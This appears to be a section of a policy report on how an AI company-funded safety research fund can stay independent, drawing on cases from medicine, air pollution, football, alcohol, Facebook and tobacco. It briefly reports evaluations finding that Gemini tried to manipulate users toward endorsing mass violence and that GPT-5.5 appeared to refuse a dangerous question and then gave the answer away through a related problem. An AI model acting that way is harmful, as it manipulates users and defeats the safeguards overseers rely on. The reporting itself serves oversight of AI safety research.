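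Funders should also pay the administrator in advance. Meridian Prime was owed about $2.5 million in September 2024, almost a year after the AISF's launch. If that sum included unpaid pledges to the fund, some funders could still pressure the administrator by withholding money, even though they had no contract with the researchers.

Ownership determines who can release the results. Public funders such as the US National Science Foundation generally leave data, intellectual property and publication rights with the grantee. A grantee with those rights can give its test to a regulator without asking permission, unless another clause in the contract restricts sharing.

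### Who may delay a paper

Some researchers settle the right to publish before they accept money from anyone with an interest in the results. A contributor to the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes a colleague who tells such funders at the outset that the results will be published whatever they show. The colleague has still shown results early to funders who also ran the programme being studied. The contributor has done the same and found it useful, because these funders know the technical details.

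Engineers at AI companies could be useful in the same way, because they may notice that a researcher tested an outdated version of a model or mistook an error message for a refusal. But a group that wants another grant may treat a company's comment as an instruction. Limiting the company's review to, say, 30 days and publishing its comments alongside the paper would keep most of the benefit and let readers see what the company asked for.

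There is sometimes a good reason to withhold safety research results. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has arranged for an independent board of biosafety and national security experts to review the results of its laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, and the review determines whether and when they come out. This is better than giving the FMF a veto, but the FMF did not state in its announcement who appoints the board or whether it has a deadline. Delay alone can do a lot of damage, since a six-month review takes up half the time on the market of a model that is replaced after a year.

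### After the grant ends

A good relationship with an AI company can be worth far more than one grant. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's outbreak-detection division. That is about 36 times the average grant in the AISF's second round. A separate division of SecureBio evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's, and no AISF rule could have removed the temptation to judge those models leniently.

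Grantees can adopt their own rules. SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results, gives developers no organisational or financial control over its assessments, and discloses in each public report whether it was paid. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* also rules out pay that depends on results, and Apollo refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

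Apollo's rule is hard to apply to a pooled fund. The AISF gave Apollo a grant from a pool that four AI companies had paid into. If an independent administrator chooses the recipients, Apollo could reasonably say that none of those companies gave it a grant. That is harder to say when the companies' own association runs the fund, as the FMF did by the time it announced Apollo's grant.

A fund could also bar grantees from working for a company for a year after testing its model. This would remove some of the temptation, but it would also put off young researchers, because the companies are among their most likely employers.

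### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt, and it helps a little with every route of funder influence. *WaPo on Industry Influence of Clinical Trials* (Robertson, 2012) describes an experiment in which physicians relied less on a journal article, and were less likely to prescribe the drug it covered, when they learned that industry had funded the study. Robertson, a law professor, still calls disclosure only half a solution. Readers learn to trust a study less, but they don't learn how much less, and they don't get a better study.

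The evidence that readers use disclosures well is also mixed. Robertson's *The Money Blind* (2011) cites a review that found disclosure had limited effects on behaviour. In Robertson's experiments, disclosure helped laypeople only when they also had advice from someone without a conflict of interest.

Disclosing projects does more to keep bad results from disappearing than keeping funders away from grantees does. US law requires researchers to register many clinical trials and, for products already on the market, to report the results within 12 months of finishing. An AI safety fund could similarly publish each study's question, method and due date when it makes the grant. A company could still pressure the researchers, but outsiders would notice if a paper never appeared.

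### The money blind

Robertson's alternative to disclosure is the "money blind", in which an intermediary stands between a drug company and the researchers who test its products, so that neither knows who the other is. Others had made related proposals, such as Sheldon Krimsky's 2003 call for a national institute that would take the industry's money and organise drug trials itself.

A study under the money blind can start with a company or a researcher. A company can pay the intermediary to have a product tested, with some stipulations about the study, and the intermediary then finds the researcher. Or a researcher can bring an idea to the intermediary. If the intermediary finds it promising, it asks the company for money, and the company agrees to pay without knowing who the researcher is or how the study will work.

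The intermediary needs enough expertise to recognise stipulations that would bias a study. Robertson's example is a safety study with too little money to detect side effects. An AI study could be underfunded in the same way. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task using only the internet, and 40% can with a model's help. With 100 people in each group, a standard significance test would detect the difference about 88% of the time. With 25 in each group, it would detect it only about a third of the time. When the test missed the difference, the company could truthfully announce that an independent study had found no significant effect.

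The blind is attractive mainly because it stops companies from rewarding researchers who please them. Robertson quotes the ethicist Arthur Schafer's warning that contract research firms with a reputation for favourable results are likely to flourish, while more scrupulous ones go out of business. A company that doesn't know who ran its last study can't steer the next one to the same people. This protection weakens once researchers publish under their own names, because the company can then offer them a job or a separate contract.

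Robertson thinks some companies might volunteer for blinding. Doctors discount ordinary industry-funded studies, so a company with a good drug gains from a test they will believe. An AI company confident in its safeguards would have the same motive. Companies that expect to do badly would lack it, so Robertson also wants journals or the government to require blinding. Two years after proposing the method, Robertson wrote in *Unreliable Biomedical Science, and a Solution?* (2013) that there was still no large-scale way to fund such work.

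### When the funder also supplies the model

The money blind is easiest to apply when researchers can get the product without the company's help. They can do this with AI models whose weights anyone can download, and partly with models that the public can use through a paid account. An intermediary could open the accounts in its own name and lend them to researchers. The AISF limited its grants to research on deployed models, which excluded some of the most important studies but would have made the money blind easier to apply.

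Ordinary accounts work much less well for studying dangerous capabilities. Companies filter questions about biological weapons, so a researcher mostly learns how good the filter is. Testing the model itself requires the company to turn the filter off. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with biological content filtering disabled from 2 to 9 April 2026. A company has good reason to want to know who is using a model without this filter.

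The companies could instead give the intermediary a batch of unfiltered accounts and let it vet the users. The companies would then see only account numbers, but they could still read the questions, and OpenAI would probably recognise a test that SecureBio had run on its earlier models. The field is also small. If only four groups can run a particular test, a company guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time. The intermediary would also need security staff, whom a fund of the AISF's size could hardly afford.

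Full blinding is therefore unrealistic for tests that need special access, but a company can still agree, before it knows who the researchers are or what they will study, to give access to anyone the intermediary approves. It can also promise not to withdraw access because of the results. If the company breaks either promise, researchers can report it, much as SecureBio commits to saying publicly when it thinks its access was insufficient.

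The AISF pooled its funders' money, which hid which company paid for which project, but the researchers still knew who the funders were. When the Frontier Model Forum announced the second round, it named all 11 grantees and their projects, so each company could see who was about to study what. Withholding the names until the studies were finished would have protected the grantees more, but also have kept outsiders from checking the awards for favouritism. A fund could compromise by publishing the projects at the start and the names at the end.

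### What the AI Safety Fund promised

All three of the AI Safety Fund's open calls, including the *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, described the fund as "independent of its funders" and said that critical views of the funders would "not preclude" an award. This meant that Meridian Prime could not disqualify a proposal for being critical, but an evaluator could still give it a lower score. The promise also applied only to the choice of proposals, so a researcher who won a grant and then found something embarrassing would have had to rely on the grant agreement.

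Meridian Prime linked to the grant agreement and the conflict-of-interest policy in its calls, but neither appears to be publicly available now. Their detailed terms are therefore unknown, including whether grantees could publish without approval, who owned the results, when Meridian Prime paid, and on what grounds it could end a grant. The agreement's file name included "Round2", so the 12 groups invited to the first round may have signed a different agreement.

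The missing conflict-of-interest policy matters because the AISF planned to have company experts on its advisory committee. Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, has a *Conflicts of interest policy* that applies to both staff and outside advisers. It also covers perceived conflicts, where an outsider could reasonably think there is a conflict even if there isn't one. By that standard, a company's employee would have a conflict when advising on a study of the company's own model. The AISF may have had an equally strict rule, but nobody can now check.

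In its calls, Meridian Prime stated a preference for open access and asked applicants how they would handle security-sensitive findings, including unexpected ones. Applicants wrote these plans, so they apparently had the first say on what to withhold. For the first round, the Frontier Model Forum published the administrator's promise that research outcomes would be publicly available on the fund's website.

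These are good signs, but they are weak evidence of independence. The FMF could easily provide better evidence by publishing both documents, including any changes it has made since taking over.

### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test is the clearest case of an AISF grantee publishing something awkward about the funders' products. SecureBio worked on the study with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. A typical question describes a virus culture that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The authors tried to write questions that nobody could answer with a search engine.

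Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, an article for *Time*, reported these scores:

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| PhD-level virologists, in their own areas of expertise | 22.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 26.9% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% |

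Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pay into the AISF, and all of their models in the table beat the experts. Newer models do better still. SecureBio found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on its question-and-answer tests.

The Frontier Model Forum credits the AISF with supporting the test's development. Chow's article doesn't mention who paid for the study, so its readers would not have learned from it that the makers of these models had helped to fund it. SecureBio also had other backers. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to measure how experts working as a group would do on the test. Open Philanthropy has also given SecureBio $4 million over three years for general support, or about $1.3 million a year, roughly four times the average grant in the AISF's first round. SecureBio could therefore risk annoying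 the AISF's funders more easily than a group with no other income.

There is no public sign that any of them tried to stop the study. The researchers sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication. According to Chow, OpenAI said it had added new protections against biological risks to its latest models, Anthropic had included results from the test in its published safety documents, and Google declined to comment. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Chow that companies without good safeguards in six months' time would be "reckless".

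This is still weak evidence that the AISF was independent, partly because the result was not very unwelcome to its funders. The companies had set up the fund to find dangerous capabilities, and the test found one in models from several companies, so no funder looked much worse than its rivals. A high score also shows that a model is good at difficult science, which its maker might be happy for customers to know.

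A fund controlled by its funders could also have let this study through. Suppose an outsider initially thinks the AISF is equally likely to be independent or controlled, and that an independent fund would produce a result like this with probability 0.9 and a controlled fund with probability 0.6. After seeing the study, the outsider should raise the probability of independence from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. A study showing that one funder's safeguards had failed while its competitors' had held would be stronger evidence of independence. If an independent fund would produce one with probability 0.4 and a controlled fund with probability 0.05, the same calculation gives 89%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a published result is good evidence of independence only if a controlled fund would probably have stopped it.

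Outsiders also see only the published work. To judge the AISF, they would need to know what happened to all 12 projects in the first round and whether anyone asked for changes to the papers. SecureBio's second grant from the AISF suggests that the funders didn't punish it for the virology test, though they would have had no reason to if they liked the result.

Some AISF grantees have criticised the funders more sharply in other work. According to Founders Pledge, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused direct requests to do so. Google then cut the rate at which Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The AISF is not known to have paid for this study, so it is better evidence of FAR.AI's independence than of the fund's. Similarly, while the OpenAI Foundation was still considering the $17.2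 million grant, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave away the answer by solving a closely related problem. Because SecureBio had a lot to lose, this report is better evidence of its independence than the virology test is.

### Does scope matter more than the rules?

*The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* distinguishes two effects that people often mean by industry bias. Industry money can affect the integrity of a study and which questions researchers study. The paper argues that the mechanisms that damage integrity can affect any research, whoever pays for it. Most of the rules above protect integrity but don't help researchers study questions that the fund would never pay for.

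A critic of industry-backed funds could therefore argue that the rules are close to irrelevant. If researchers could carry out 20 studies that would embarrass AI companies, but a fund's scope covers only five, even perfect rules can protect no more than five. A fund open to all 20 would still produce ten if its funders blocked half. A company that understood this would willingly give up its vote on grants if it could write the call for proposals. The AISF's calls fit this worry fairly well, since they left out studies of whether companies keep their promises.

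The best reply is that outsiders can see a narrow scope but not interference. Anyone could read the AISF's calls for proposals, see what was missing and offer to fund it elsewhere. When a funder quietly blocks ten studies, other funders don't know which ones to replace. Interference also makes published studies less credible, because readers can't tell whether a reassuring result is true or merely one the funders allowed. If the scope is narrow but strict rules prevent interference, readers can at least trust reassuring results on the subjects the fund covers.

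An industry-backed fund can reasonably exclude some AI safety work if other funders pay for that work and the companies can't narrow the fund's scope after a result they dislike. The fund can guard against such narrowing by fixing its scope for several years, or by having people without ties to the companies set it. Ensuring that others pay for the excluded work is harder, because a large industry-backed fund may lead philanthropists to think that AI safety research already has enough money.

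## How well such rules have held in other industries

None of the AISF's 23 grants has led to a public dispute between a grantee and a funder. This may be because the fund's rules are good, or because nobody has tested them yet. Carmakers, a sports league, drinks companies, Facebook and the tobacco companies all had similar arrangements for outside research, and there are records of the pressure each arrangement came under.

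### What company money does to results

The best evidence that sponsors affect results comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funding source. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

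The sponsored studies did about as well as the rest on standard checks for bias, so a careful reader of their methods would not have spotted the problem. The difference probably comes from choices made before and after a study is run, such as testing a drug against a weak competitor or leaving a bad result unpublished. Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

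Evidence from other fields is patchier. *Declared funding and authorship by alcohol industry actors in the scientific literature* calls the evidence of bias robust for drugs and devices but less clear for nutrition. According to *The emperor has no clothes*, every systematic review of alcohol and heart disease with links to industry funding reported benefits from light drinking, while the wider literature was mixed. But companies may simply have funded scientists who already believed in the benefits.

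The Cochrane review compares studies with and without a manufacturer's sponsorship. It has no separate category for company money that passes through an independent body, so it does not settle whether an intermediary helps. Evidence on how intermediaries perform has to come from individual cases.

### Half from the regulator, half from the carmakers

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), founded in Boston in 1980, studies the health effects of air pollution. About half of its core funding comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from vehicle and engine makers. The companies tend to worry that a study will exaggerate the harm from exhaust fumes, while the EPA tends to worry that a study will understate it and weaken the case for regulation.

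Neither the EPA nor the motor vehicle industry pays for particular studies at the Health Effects Institute (HEI). In its record of one HEI project, *Extended Follow-Up and Spatial Analysis of the American Cancer Society Study*, the EPA says it awards one overall grant and does not fund or set up the projects within it. A committee of outside scientists chooses the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results and publishes its comments with them.

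HEI's hardest test began with research it had not funded. The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six US cities than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other risks. A larger study using American Cancer Society data found a 17% difference between its most and least polluted cities. The EPA relied on both when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Some members of Congress and companies that would have to pay for cleaner air demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it refused and asked HEI to arrange an independent check.

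HEI gave the job to a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team got access to the confidential data, audited them against the original records, and tried other statistical models. In July 2000 it largely confirmed both studies. It also found that air pollution did less harm to better-educated people, and that sulphur dioxide was associated with mortality too, which made it harder to attribute the deaths to fine particles alone.

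The Health Effects Institute (HEI) later had to correct research it had paid for. In 2002, scientists at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems with the statistical model behind most studies of daily pollution and deaths, including HEI's own study of 90 US cities. HEI published a reanalysis of that study and others. In the 90-city study, the estimated increase in daily deaths for each extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air fell from 0.41% to between 0.21% and 0.27%, depending on the method. Within about three years, HEI had published one result that the carmakers had reason to dislike and another that weakened the EPA's case.

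Almost two decades after the reanalysis, critics were still accusing the EPA of relying on "secret science", and its administrator, Scott Pruitt, took up the complaint. HEI could show that the original researchers had analysed their data properly, but some opponents wanted access to the data. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes a 2017 study that reached the same main conclusion from Medicare records, which are more widely available.

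### The football league and its critic

In 2012 the National Football League pledged $30 million for research on brain injuries and other health problems, while thousands of former players were suing it over head injuries. The money was to go through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a charity that Congress created to raise private money for the NIH, the US government's medical research agency. The NIH would choose the grants, and the agreement gave the league no say.

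In 2015 the NIH chose a team led by Robert Stern of Boston University for a seven-year, $16 million study. The team wanted to find ways of detecting chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head, in living people. Stern had criticised the National Football League (NFL) and filed a court statement opposing its settlement with former players. NFL representatives complained to the NIH and the Foundation for the NIH that Stern was biased and that the review had been unfair. The NIH investigated the complaints, kept its choice, and paid for the whole study from its own budget.

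In May 2016 the Democratic staff of a House of Representatives committee concluded in a report that the league had tried to steer the grant away from Stern. They noted that one of the league's medical advisers who objected had been part of a competing application, and criticised the foundation for failing to do its job as an intermediary. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the league had used its "unrestricted gift as leverage". The league rejected the allegations, according to *House report NFL attempted to influence brain injury study*, an article on its website.

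In a 21-page letter, the committee's Republican leaders asked for an independent review of the NIH and the foundation, according to *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study* (Fainaru-Wada and Fainaru, 2016). They suggested that NIH officials had themselves involved the league's representatives throughout the process. The two parties disagreed about who was to blame, but both described direct contact between the league and the officials, which an intermediary is supposed to prevent.

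Because the league had no vote, it could not change the choice of researcher, but it could still decline to pay for Stern's study. About $16 million of the $30 million it had pledged was unspent when the agreement expired in 2017, ESPN reported. The study survived because the NIH could find another $16 million, which is more than the whole AISF. A small fund whose donor backed out in this way would have had to cancel the grant.

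### A trial designed with its donors

The same foundation was already collecting money for a trial of moderate drinking that was to cost about $100 million. The trial would randomly assign 7,800 people to have one alcoholic drink a day or none, and compare their rates of heart disease and diabetes. Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard pledged $67.7 million through the foundation, and the NIH's alcohol institute planned to add $20 million, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018).

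The trial started in February 2018. In March *The New York Times* reported that officials had courted the drinks companies, and the NIH director ordered a review. Enrolment stopped in May. In June Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew, telling the foundation that the controversy threatened the study's credibility (KFF Health News, *Beer Giant Pulls Funding Pledge For NIH Study*). The NIH ended the trial a week later. By then the trial had spent $11.8 million of company money, according to Healio (2018), and $4 million of public money. It had enrolled only 105 participants, Outsourcing-Pharma reported. The trial therefore spent about $150,000 per participant and produced no result.

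Most of the damage had happened years before the trial enrolled its first participant. In *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020) examined e-mails from June 2013 to February 2015 that the NIH published with its review. Two university researchers had approached Diageo in 2013, and other companies and trade bodies then joined in. The companies and trade bodies discussed nearly every part of the design with the researchers and officials, including the sample size, the choice of countries, whether to count breast cancer as an outcome, and how to present negative results. An executive suggested a narrower age range, and a researcher assured the companies that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe".

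Outside reviewers for the NIH found that the trial was too small and too short to show much about cancer. Its main outcome also left out heart failure, so the trial "could show benefits while missing harms". If half the participants were women, 0.3% of women who don't drink developed breast cancer each year, and a daily drink raised that rate by a tenth, there would be about 39 cases among the drinkers and 35 among the abstainers after six years. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference of four cases.

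Mitchell and colleagues argue that the companies, the officials and the researchers produced this design together. The officials thought the trial could not go ahead without industry money, so they had to persuade the companies that the trial served company interests. This reading of the e-mails is fairly persuasive, though the researchers stand by the scientific integrity of their decisions. The companies also wanted the NIH to have a central role, because other scientists would then be more likely to accept the findings. A respected intermediary can therefore make a badly biased study more harmful, because people are more likely to believe it.

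In its response to the review, the NIH (2018) reported no problems with the foundation's written agreement for the trial. But even a faultless agreement may offer no protection if the donors and researchers have already discussed the design before it is signed. According to the AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, staff at the alcohol institute had also concealed information from their supervisors, so their own agency didn't know what it was approving.

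The NIH's new rules therefore mostly cover what happens before a grant competition. Staff must disclose earlier contacts with possible donors. Outside scientists may not help write calls for proposals, and the NIH must discuss planned calls in an open session. The NIH also decided to keep a central record of partnerships it had turned down for non-scientific reasons, so that a company refused by one institute could not quietly try another. An AI safety fund could do the equivalent by publishing who commented on a draft call and what they asked for.

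### Foundations paid, but Facebook had the data

Social Science One tried to keep a company entirely out of the funding of research that used its data. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set it up in 2018 so that academics could study Facebook's effect on elections and democracy. Eight foundations with very different politics, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, contributed $11 million, a sum reported in Stanford Law School's *Researchers Finally Get Access To Data On Facebook's Role In Political Discourse*. The Social Science Research Council, a non-profit, held the pooled money and helped run peer review, while Facebook provided only data.

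King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, start from a deadlock. A company's employees and consultants can see its data but can't publish freely, while outside academics can publish freely but can't see the data. Their solution was to split the academics into two groups:

- Senior scholars on a commission sign confidentiality agreements and can ask the company for anything they need. They give up the right to publish from it, and cannot apply for the grants.
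- Other academics compete for grants, receive the data that the commission has arranged, and publish without the company's approval.

Outside reviewers scored the proposals and the commission made the final decisions. Neither Facebook nor the foundations had a vote. If Facebook broke its agreement, the commission had a duty to tell the public and didn't need Facebook's permission.

Facebook still kept a good deal of power. It appointed the two chairs jointly with the foundations, chose the general topics, and could step in if a project threatened users' privacy or the company's legal position or trade secrets. King and Persily thought no company would take part without such rights, which is probably true. Facebook also described the research as "entirely prospective", meaning it would study future elections. The main dataset began on 1 January 2017, less than two months after the US election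 that had caused most of the controversy.

Peer reviewers selected the first grantees without input from Facebook, as planned, according to Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019). King and Persily had expected to make the data available in about two months. But in August 2019, more than a year after the launch, the foundations complained that 83 researchers had only part of the data they had been told to expect, and that some could not do their projects at all. They gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver the rest.

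Facebook missed the deadline, although it released another dataset in September. On 1 October the Hewlett Foundation, one of the eight funders, announced that the funders would give no further support and that the programme would wind down by the end of the year. In a joint statement, Social Science One and Facebook thanked the funders for their help over a "planned one year term" and said they would carry on. In December the chairs and the European advisory committee complained in public, as the model required. Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* said that Facebook had still not provided "anything approaching adequate data access".

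Nelson (2019) promised in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* that the council would pay existing grants in full, whether or not the researchers received the data, and would not ask for anything back. The council would fund recently approved researchers only if they could work with the data already available.

The full dataset came out in February 2020, after 20 months. *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* describes it as covering 38 million web addresses shared on Facebook. To protect users' privacy, Facebook had added random noise to the numbers and left some out, which can bias results if researchers don't correct for it. In September 2021 *The Washington Post* reported that Facebook had also mistakenly left out about half of its US users, a more serious problem, and that researchers had been using the incomplete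 data for more than a year and a half. There is no sign that the omission was deliberate, but the commission had not caught it despite its privileged access.

*Alternatives to Social Science One* (Levi and Rajala, 2020) argues that a powerful third party makes sense for very sensitive data but that most partnerships don't need one. It suggests that a company could release whatever data it is comfortable sharing to any academic who wants it, since even partial data may be better than what researchers can get elsewhere. Levi and Rajala were working on a project of this kind themselves. Their approach would have released some data sooner, but it lets a company withhold whatever would embarrass it.

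### The tobacco lawyers' separate track

In January 1954, as evidence linking smoking to cancer mounted, US tobacco companies promised in newspaper advertisements to pay for independent research into the question. The body they created, later named the Council for Tobacco Research, spent close to $300 million on outside research before it closed under the industry's 1998 settlement with US states. Its grantmaking looked respectable, since a board of outside scientists reviewed the ordinary grants and many went to good researchers at leading universities.

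The council also had a second track of "special projects", which the companies' lawyers chose and the scientific board did not review. In a 2006 ruling against the industry, the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had used these projects to produce evidence and friendly expert witnesses for court cases and hearings in Congress. The work still carried the council's name. The ordinary grants also helped the companies, because much of the money went to basic biology that had little bearing on whether cigarettes kill people, and the companies could cite it as proof that they were looking for the truth.

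The council also pressured researchers outside the lawyers' track. Freddy Homburger exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke in the early 1970s and found tumours in their throats. The council had replaced his grant with a contract that gave it more control over publication. Homburger later recalled that its representatives asked him not to use the word "cancer" in the paper and threatened to cut off his funding.

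The tobacco companies' Center for Indoor Air Research awarded some grants after peer review and let company executives choose others. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared the two groups in 1996 and found that the projects chosen by executives were more likely to support the industry's position on second-hand smoke. Both groups had the same funders and intermediary, so the difference probably reflects who chose the projects. But the executives also picked more projects about second-hand smoke, so part of the difference may come from the topics.

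### What goes with success

| | Did the funders want different results? | Could a funder still withhold money? | Who controlled the data? | Who could talk to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Often: a regulator and the companies it regulates | Only from the institute as a whole | Harvard and the American Cancer Society, which gave the new team access | Funders dealt with the institute, which dealt with the researchers |
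| NFL | One funder | Yes, and it did | The researchers | The league complained directly to officials |
| Alcohol trial | No: five drinks companies | Yes, most of the pledge was unspent | The researchers | Companies, officials and researchers discussed the design for almost two years |
| Social Science One | They had different politics, but none of them sold the product | Existing grants were safe | Facebook | The commission dealt with Facebook, and grantees published freely |
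| Council for Tobacco Research | No: tobacco companies | Yes | Varied, with some control by contract | Lawyers chose projects and dealt with researchers |

HEI is the only clear success, plausibly because it is the only case in which the funders tended to want opposite results. If carmakers had pressed HEI to soften the reanalysis, the EPA would have had a strong reason to expose them. If the EPA had pressed HEI to soften the correction almost three years later, carmakers would have had the same reason to expose the EPA. The five drinks companies all hoped for the same answer, so they had no reason to watch each other. Adding funders is therefore much more useful when they would be hurt by different mistakes.

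Paying in advance protects grantees but doesn't guarantee that they can do the research. The Social Science Research Council could pay its researchers in full but couldn't get them the data that some of their projects needed. In the NFL case, by contrast, the researchers could do their work, but the donor had kept most of its money.

The three remaining cases all had problems, and in each one funders had direct contact with the people choosing or designing studies. Denying donors a vote does little if they can still contact the people who vote. In two of the cases, the formal rules were sound. The NFL had no vote, and the NIH found nothing wrong with the foundation's agreement on the alcohol trial.

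In the NFL case, the NIH had enough money of its own to do without the donor. None of these arrangements was designed to provide that independence. An administrator that depends on its funders' money cannot defy a threat to withdraw it, however good its rules are.

### How little five cases can prove

People remember these cases because something dramatic happened, so the cases are a poor guide to how often intermediaries fail. Two of the five involve the same foundation, which has run many other partnerships without a public scandal. If HEI is the only success and the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 72%. They aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

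There are also too few cases to isolate the effect of each feature. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and five cases cover at most five of them. HEI had most of the good features and the tobacco council had almost none, so either might have ended the same way with one feature changed. HEI also had a regulator with legal power over its other funders, which may have mattered more than any of its rules.

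Some private intermediaries may have clean records only because no outsider has seen their e-mails. Journalists got many of the alcohol trial's documents through freedom of information requests, which they could make because the NIH is a government agency, and the tobacco companies' papers came out through lawsuits. Outsiders can't make freedom of information requests to Meridian Prime or the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which are private bodies.

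### Where AI is different

AI companies have more to gain than tobacco companies did from research that finds dangers in their products. Tobacco companies had no safe cigarette to switch to, but an AI company that learns its model can help with a cyberattack can often add a safeguard. The tobacco council is therefore a poor guide to what AI companies want from research. It is more useful for predicting what happens once the results become evidence in court, because a company facing a lawsuit over its model has much the same reason as a tobacco company to let its lawyers choose the studies.

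The AISF's funders also weren't balanced as HEI's were. Four are philanthropic, but none is a regulator, and a philanthropist doesn't lose much if a study wrongly reassures the public. The Alignment Project looks more like HEI, since it combines a government institute with AI companies. But the British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and it has much less power over the project's American companies than the EPA has over carmakers. An insurer that had to pay for accidents caused by AI would be a better counterweight, because falsely reassuring results would cost it money.

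The AISF had more secure funding than the NFL and alcohol arrangements. Meridian Prime held most of the money in cash before the open calls began, so the companies could not have threatened to withhold it.

The Facebook case is the closest match for research that needs special access. An AI company that promises researchers an unfiltered model could deliver it late, or provide a version that differs from the one its customers use, without anyone intending to mislead. The AISF mostly avoided this problem by limiting its grants to deployed models. A fund that wants to go beyond deployed models could wait until the company provides access before awarding grants, and have someone check that it is the right model.

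Slowness is the biggest obstacle to copying HEI. Its reanalysis took about three years, which was acceptable because the air people breathed had changed little in that time. If checking a test of an AI model took three years, the company would probably have replaced the model by then, perhaps several times. An AI fund would need to have its referee, data agreements and reviewers ready before a dispute starts.

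## What happens when an administrator closes

The AISF's first administrator closed because it ran out of money, whereas the arrangements in other industries mostly got into trouble over what the research might find.

### Meridian's closure

On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced a wind-down. A wind-down is the orderly closing of an organisation, in which it pays its debts, ends its contracts and passes on what it holds for others. Meridian was a non-profit consultancy that had worked since 1997 on problems such as climate, food systems and public health. Its board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, said it was "out of runway", and it blamed a financial crisis caused by a shrinking pipeline of projects and a bad funding climate for US non-profits.

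Most of Meridian's staff would lose their jobs, and the general counsel, Laurie Ristino, would manage what remained. Meridian promised to find a new sponsor for every organisation it sponsored, but to move its other initiatives only where feasible. It planned to finish by the end of September but was still looking for money to pay for the transition. An organisation that is closing has to pay accountants, lawyers and people to answer grantees' questions when it has the least money to spend.

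The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) dates Meridian's announcement to June 2025, both on its page about the fund and in its annual report. This appears to be a mistake, because Meridian's notice gives the May date, as does a message to grantees of the Lacuna Fund, another pooled fund that Meridian ran. The FMF received the first of the AISF's money on 11 June, so it may have confused the two events. Going by the May date, Meridian had 101 days to review proposals between the last AISF deadline and its announcement, somewhat fewer than the FMF's date implies.

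### How a solvent fund loses its administrator

An administrator can hold millions of dollars and still be unable to pay its staff, because most of the money is for other people's purposes. The balance sheet in *Meridian Institute*, Impala's profile of the charity, shows how this happened.

| Meridian Institute, end of September | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $19.1 million | $14.7 million |
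| Advance payments for work still to do | $18.6 million | $12.0 million |
| Unpaid bills and similar debts | $2.5 million | $4.8 million |
| Net assets with donor restrictions | $4.1 million | $4.3 million |
| Net assets without donor restrictions | −$1.1 million | −$1.7 million |

Meridian had $14.7 million in cash, but it also had $12.0 million of work to do for clients who had already paid and $4.3 million in restricted funds. Those two amounts exceeded its cash by about $1.7 million. Meridian therefore had nothing to spare, but the gap is not evidence that it misspent restricted money, some of which may have been in grants it had not yet received. Advance payments had also fallen by more than a third in a year, and unpaid bills had almost doubled.

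Kindora's *Meridian Institute* gives a small loss for the year to September 2024, with revenue of $38.1 million and expenses of $38.7 million. An organisation with savings could have survived many such years, but Meridian's free reserves were already below zero, so it had no savings to draw on when it lost federal funding. The advance payments covered less than four months of spending at $3.2 million a month.

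The AISF could not have kept the institute open. Even a 7% charge on a $10 million fund, spread over three years, would have covered only about 0.6% of the institute's annual spending, and the donors' restrictions prevented the institute from spending the rest of the fund on itself.

Meridian Prime, a separate charity, held the AISF's money, so the institute's creditors would normally have had no claim on it. But Meridian Prime had no employees of its own, so once the institute laid off its staff, the fund had hardly anyone to review proposals, sign contracts or keep the books.

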